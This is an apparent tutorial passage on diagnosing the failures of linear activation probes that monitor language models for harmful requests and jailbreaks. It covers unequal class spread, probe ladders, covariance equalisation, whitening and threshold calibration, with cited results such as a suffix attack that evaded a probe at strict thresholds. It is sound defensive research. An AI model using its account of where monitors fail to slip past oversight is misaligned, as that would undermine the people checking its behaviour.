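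An alarm from a general two-sample test could come from a shift in the mean, a change in spread or a harmless change in what users are asking about. To isolate spread, a developer can subtract each sample's mean and compare the covariances of what remains. If the samples contain several types of request, the developer has to do this within each type, because otherwise a change in the mix would look like a change in spread.

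## How can one tell whether unequal spread is what limits a monitor?

A linear monitor may miss harmful requests at a strict threshold because the classes differ in spread, but also because the developer set the threshold on the wrong benign traffic, estimated the covariance matrix from too few examples, or trained on harmful requests that differ on average from current attacks. The five steps below separate these causes, starting with the data because a flaw there would invalidate every later comparison.

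### Step 1: match the harmful and benign requests

Differences in topic, length or format alone can create a gap in spread. The developer should therefore pair each harmful request with benign ones that match it in all three, including the final punctuation. For *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) discarded early versions of their test sets because length and templates revealed the labels.

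To check the matching, the developer can train a simple classifier on length, punctuation and word counts alone. If it separates the classes well, the matching has failed. The developer can also test whether the monitor separates two benign sets from different sources. Alotaibi and Ahmed's early-layer probe mostly detected where a prompt came from. It separated two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.866, but reached only 0.643 when separating harmful from benign prompts within a single benchmark.

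The developer then splits the requests into training, validation and test sets, keeping all versions of a template in the same set.

### Step 2: compare the scores class by class

The developer should look at the monitor's scores on test requests rather than the total variance of the activations, because activations may vary mostly along directions that the monitor barely uses. The useful figures are the mean and standard deviation of each class's scores, the upper percentiles of the benign scores (95th, 99th and 99.9th) and the lower percentiles of the harmful scores.

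The Gaussian formulas given earlier then give two predictions of the detection rate. One assumes equal spread and uses only the AUROC, while the other uses the two measured standard deviations.

| Measured detection rate | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Agrees with both predictions | Little difference in spread along the score |
| Agrees only with the prediction from separate standard deviations | Unequal spread along the score |
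| Agrees with neither | Heavy tails, skew or several clusters |

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, report a case where the equal-spread prediction fails badly. They tested a logistic regression probe on Mistral 7B against SAA, an attack that adds an adversarial suffix to a request. The probe's AUROC was 0.968, so with equal Gaussian spreads it would have caught about 76% of the attacks at a 2.8% false-positive rate and 58% at 0.8%. It actually caught 47% at the first rate and none at the second. The 500 attack prompts shared one underlying request and differed mainly in their suffixes, so their scores may have formed a tight cluster near the looser threshold, which would be weak evidence about the spread of harmful requests in general.

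Scores are often close to Gaussian. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, measured the shape of each class's scores for many probes and datasets. Skewness was within ±0.5 in 73% of cases, and excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and rises with heavier tails, was within ±1 in 79%. The t-distribution that eliminated nine tenths of detections in the earlier example has an excess kurtosis of 6. However, the datasets covered truthfulness, gender and standard language tasks, not harmful requests, and kurtosis does not reliably describe the top 0.1% of scores.

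### Step 3: fit a ladder of probes

A monitor's scores can look equally spread even when the activations differ in spread along many other directions. To test whether this difference limits the monitor, the developer trains increasingly flexible probes on the same activations.

| Probe | What it can use | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Class means | None |
| Shrinkage LDA | Means and one shared covariance matrix | Difference of means |
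| L2 logistic regression | Any flat boundary | Shrinkage LDA |
| Diagonal QDA | Each class's variances, but no correlations | The same probe with shared variances |
| Regularised QDA | Each class's covariance matrix | The same probe with a shared matrix |
| Learned quadratic probe | Squared scores along learned directions | L2 logistic regression |

When LDA beats the difference of means, that reflects correlated noise, not unequal spread. Diagonal QDA may lose to LDA even when the classes differ greatly in spread, so such a loss doesn't rule out unequal spread.

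Each probe needs its own threshold, set to give the same false-positive rate on the same benign validation requests. The developer then compares detection rates on the test set and bootstraps a confidence interval for each difference, which means drawing test requests at random with replacement, recalculating the difference, and repeating this many times. Tehabsim and colleagues used 2,000 repetitions. Both probes must be scored on the same draw because many of the same requests are difficult for both. If the developer also redraws the validation requests and resets the thresholds each time, the intervals include the uncertainty in the thresholds.

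LDA can also fail because its covariance estimate is poor. A developer can test for this by training LDA separately on two halves of the data and comparing the resulting directions. Alpman and Altun ran this test on four tasks, with 54 to 150 examples per half. When they shrank the covariance matrix 30% of the way towards equal, uncorrelated variances, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.08 to 0.18. With full shrinkage, which gives the difference of means, the similarity was 0.78 to 0.97.

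More stable directions don't always make better monitors. For probes trained on JailbreakBench and tested on XSTest, increasing shrinkage from almost nothing to the maximum raised AUROC from 0.916 to 0.976. On TruthfulQA, a set of true and false answers, AUROC rose from 0.853 to about 0.93, then fell to 0.873 at maximum shrinkage. The developer therefore has to tune shrinkage on held-out data before concluding that LDA's flat boundary is what limits the monitor.

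### Step 4: equalise the covariances

Suppose a quadratic probe does better. The developer can test whether a difference in covariance is responsible by removing that difference and training the probes again. For a request in class k, the new activation is

x′ = μₖ + Σ^(1/2) Σₖ^(−1/2) (x − μₖ)

where Σ is the average of the two covariance matrices. The formula subtracts the class mean, rescales the class to a variance of 1 in every direction with no correlations, gives it the average covariance, and adds the mean back. Both classes then have the covariance matrix Σ, and their means have not moved.

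For Gaussian classes, this leaves the AUROC of every linear monitor unchanged, because that AUROC depends only on the means and the sum of the two covariance matrices. The average of a quadratic score can now differ between the classes only because of their means. If the quadratic probe's advantage disappears, it came from the difference in covariance. If the advantage remains, the probe is using something else, such as separate clusters of harmless questions that sound alarming.

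This idea has precedents in two 2024 papers. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* gives images from one class the mean and other simple statistics of a second class, then checks whether a classifier assigns the altered images to the second class. *Representation Surgery* derives a map for steering that matches both means and covariances. It points out that matching only the means leaves the covariances unchanged, so a nonlinear classifier may still separate the classes.

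Estimating the two matrices is the difficult part. *Adapting Without Gradients* (2026) stabilises a similar map by adding a constant to every variance before taking square roots. With fewer than two examples per dimension, it uses only the variances. For a monitor with thousands of activation values, the developer would probably have to estimate the matrices in only a few dozen directions, including the monitor's own. Before doing so, they would probably also have to repeat step 3 in those directions to confirm that the quadratic advantage remains.

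The transformation also adds noise, which could weaken a quadratic probe even if its advantage did not come from covariance. As a control, the developer can replace the target Σ with the class's own covariance matrix, estimated from different examples. This adds similar noise but preserves the difference in covariance between the classes, so the quadratic probe should keep its advantage. The test is only a diagnostic, because the formula requires the label of each request.

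### Whitening does not equalise the classes

Whitening applies one transformation to all the data so that the combined activations have a variance of 1 in every direction. Because both classes undergo the same transformation, the ratios between their variances stay the same. Whitening therefore can't remove unequal spread, and it makes no difference to unregularised LDA or QDA.

It does change a probe with an L2 penalty. In whitened coordinates, the penalty of an ordinary logistic regression probe is

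λ(v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …)

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the probe's weights, λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the corresponding directions before whitening, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Low-variance directions are expensive to use, so the probe favours high-variance ones. If topic or phrasing accounts for most of the variance, the probe may rely on those instead of harm. Whitening before training makes every direction equally expensive.

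In September 2026, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues tested whitening on image and text classifiers in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Whitening raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped on CelebA, where hair colour is correlated with gender. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the misleading cue is a negation word. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not lie along high-variance directions and may be needed for the task.

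Whitening amplifies noise when the number of dimensions is close to the number of examples because, as with QDA, the sample underestimates the variance of some directions, and whitening magnifies them. In simulations with 1,000 examples, whitening with the raw covariance matrix performed poorly with about 1,000 noise dimensions. Performance recovered with many more dimensions because the probe could spread its weights over them.

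Holstege and colleagues' remedy is a form of shrinkage that adjusts each variance separately. A developer can add whitened logistic regression to the ladder, but any improvement would suggest that misleading high-variance features or a badly placed penalty had limited the monitor, rather than unequal spread between the classes.

### Step 5: repeat on new benign sources and new kinds of harm

The last step is to test whether the results hold outside the original data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) evaluates malicious-prompt classifiers by leaving out one whole dataset at a time. The developer should also hold out benign sources and categories of harm in this way, since an advantage that disappears on a new dataset probably came from the phrasing of the old one.

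Thresholds transfer especially poorly from one set of prompts to another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the threshold of their middle-layer probe so that it flagged 1% of a general collection of instructions. At that threshold, the probe flagged 26% of JailbreakBench's benign prompts (95% interval 18% to 35%) and 15% of a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

A mixed benign population can break a threshold even if the unusual requests are rare. Suppose 95% of benign traffic resembles the general instructions and 5% resembles the JailbreakBench prompts. The overall false-positive rate is then

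0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 26% = 2.25%

and the small group causes 58% of the false alarms. As with the alarming but harmless questions discussed earlier, returning to 1% means raising the threshold for everyone.

In all four models tested, the linear probe of Tehabsim and colleagues flagged 12% to 20% of real user prompts from ToxicChat, although its threshold was set to flag 5% of curated instructions. Some instructions from the same curated collection were in the probe's training data, which probably gave the calibration prompts unusually low scores. When the researchers reset the threshold on ToxicChat, average detection across 12 kinds of jailbreak fell from 77–95% to 40–71%, because the higher figures had depended on a false-positive rate well above the target.

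In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. A transferred threshold can also be too high. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), an internal harmfulness score caught 3% of harmful prompts after the benign data changed, compared with 25% at the best threshold.

A developer can tell a bad threshold from a bad score by resetting the threshold on benign requests from the new source and measuring detection again. Alpman and Altun's difference-of-means probes flagged 27% of XSTest's safe prompts with a threshold from another dataset. With the threshold reset to flag 5% of safe prompts, the probes still caught 86% of the unsafe ones, so the threshold was the main fault. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite problem, a bad score, in a text classifier that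 detects prompt injection. The classifier scored benign documents so high that a 1% false-positive rate required the maximum possible threshold, at which it missed at least 98% of the attacks.

### Comparing probes trained on different sources

If detection drops on a new source even after recalibration, the developer may want to know whether harm lies in a different direction there. Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weights, but this gives equal importance to directions in which activations hardly vary. Mahalanobis cosine similarity accounts for the variance:

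MCS(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

Here u and v are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is a covariance matrix from the new source. If Σ is the covariance of all the new activations, MCS is the correlation between the two probes' scores on them.

In June 2026, Ying and colleagues tested how well the similarity between two probes, each trained on a different dataset, predicted the first probe's AUROC on the second probe's dataset. The table gives R², the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight line explains, for truthfulness datasets in Llama-3.3-70B.

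| Similarity measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | 0.44 |
| MCS with diagonal covariance | 0.44 |
| MCS with pooled within-class covariance | 0.83 |
| MCS with total covariance | 0.98 |

Total covariance works better because it includes the separation between the class means. With equally common classes, it is

Σ_total = ½(Σ₀ + Σ₁) + ¼(μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ

Let s be the gap between the class means along the first probe's direction, divided by the pooled standard deviation. AUROC is then Φ(s/√2), which flattens as s grows. MCS with the pooled matrix is proportional to s, so it does not flatten. With the total matrix and well-separated classes, MCS is approximately s/√(4 + s²), which flattens in nearly the same way as AUROC, so the relation between the two is almost a straight line.

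The relation is weaker when the reference probe is a difference of means, with an R² of 0.79. Computing MCS also requires labels from the new source, so it is mainly useful for explaining a drop in AUROC, not for avoiding the need to measure AUROC. MCS can't diagnose unequal spread, because swapping the two classes' covariance matrices leaves the total covariance unchanged but can greatly change the detection rate at a strict threshold.

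### How many requests the tests need

If a monitor has a false-positive rate of p, the probability that it flags none of n independent benign requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If a monitor flags none of 3,000 benign requests, the developer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-positive rate is below about 0.1%. The table shows how many benign requests are needed to support the same conclusion if the monitor flags some of them.

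| False positives observed | Benign requests needed for an upper limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 3 | about 7,800 |
| 10 | about 17,000 |

An upper limit of 0.01% requires ten times as many.

The threshold is similarly uncertain. If a developer sets it so that ten of 10,000 benign requests score above it, the true false-positive rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With only 200 calibration prompts and a target of 5%, Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone could raise the measured rate on new prompts to about 9%. A developer with too few benign requests for a 0.1% threshold can run the ladder at 1%, but the probe that performs best there may not perform best at 0.1%.

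Estimating a detection rate takes fewer requests. For a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 harmful requests and 3 points with 1,000. These margins assume that the requests are independent, so 500 versions of one attack provide far less information than 500 independent requests. They also assume that future traffic resembles the test set.

### An invented example

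Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a logistic regression monitor with an AUROC of 0.983 and tests it on 20,000 benign and 2,000 harmful requests, matched for topic, length and format. The original threshold flagged 1% of general instructions, but it flags 6% of the benign test requests and catches 93% of the harmful ones. The developer then resets the threshold to flag 1% of separate benign requests from the same source as the test set, and the monitor catches 75% of the harmful requests.

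Benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.00, and harmful scores have a mean of 3.00 and a standard deviation of 0.98. The benign 99th percentile is 2.34, almost exactly the Gaussian value. The detection rate also matches the equal-spread prediction, so there is no sign of unequal spread in the scores. The developer then fits the other probes and sets each threshold to give 1% false positives.

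| Probe | Original data | Covariances equalised | New sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 51% | 51% | 44% |
| Shrinkage LDA | 74% | 74% | 66% |
| L2 logistic regression | 75% | 75% | 67% |
| Diagonal, shared variances | 47% | 47% | 40% |
| Diagonal QDA | 54% | 47% | 44% |
| Regularised QDA | 83% | 74% | 71% |
| Learned quadratic probe | 85% | 75% | 74% |

LDA does much better than the difference of means because it cancels correlated noise. Doubling the training data raises LDA's detection rate by less than a point, so its covariance estimate is good enough. The learned quadratic probe beats logistic regression by 10 points, with a 95% interval of 7 to 13. That lead disappears when the covariances are equal but remains in the noise control, and it is 7 points on new sources.

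The diagnosis is that the classes differ in spread along directions the linear monitor doesn't use. A gain of this size is plausible, since an ideal quadratic monitor would catch about 88% of harmful requests if they had 50% more variance than benign ones in 40 independent directions. The developer should add a quadratic term and recalibrate the threshold, which was wrong for this traffic regardless of the boundary's shape.

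### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Resetting the threshold on new benign data restores the false-positive rate, and detection remains acceptable | Recalibrate on recent real traffic |
| A few kinds of benign request cause most false alarms | Train on more varied benign data, including those kinds |
| LDA improves with more data or better-tuned shrinkage | Improve the covariance estimate or use fewer directions |
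| Spread differs along the monitor's own score, but quadratic probes add nothing | Choose linear weights for the strict threshold, or use a cascade |
| A quadratic advantage disappears after equalising and persists on new sources | Add a quadratic term |
| A quadratic advantage survives equalising | Try other nonlinear probes, since spread is not the main cause |
| The average jailbroken request scores below the threshold | Train on such jailbreaks or read earlier tokens |

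Recalibration corrects the false-positive rate but doesn't separate the classes any better, so it may reveal that the monitor catches too few harmful requests to be useful.

More varied benign data may not be enough either. He and colleagues note that earlier probes still raised false alarms on expert biology text, even though they had been trained on plenty of benign text from the field. They attribute these errors to a training objective that lets a few high-scoring tokens decide the result. Their alternative averages the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows and, for benign exchanges, also penalises variation among the high scores. This narrows the upper tail of the benign class, and the monitor still scores each token linearly.
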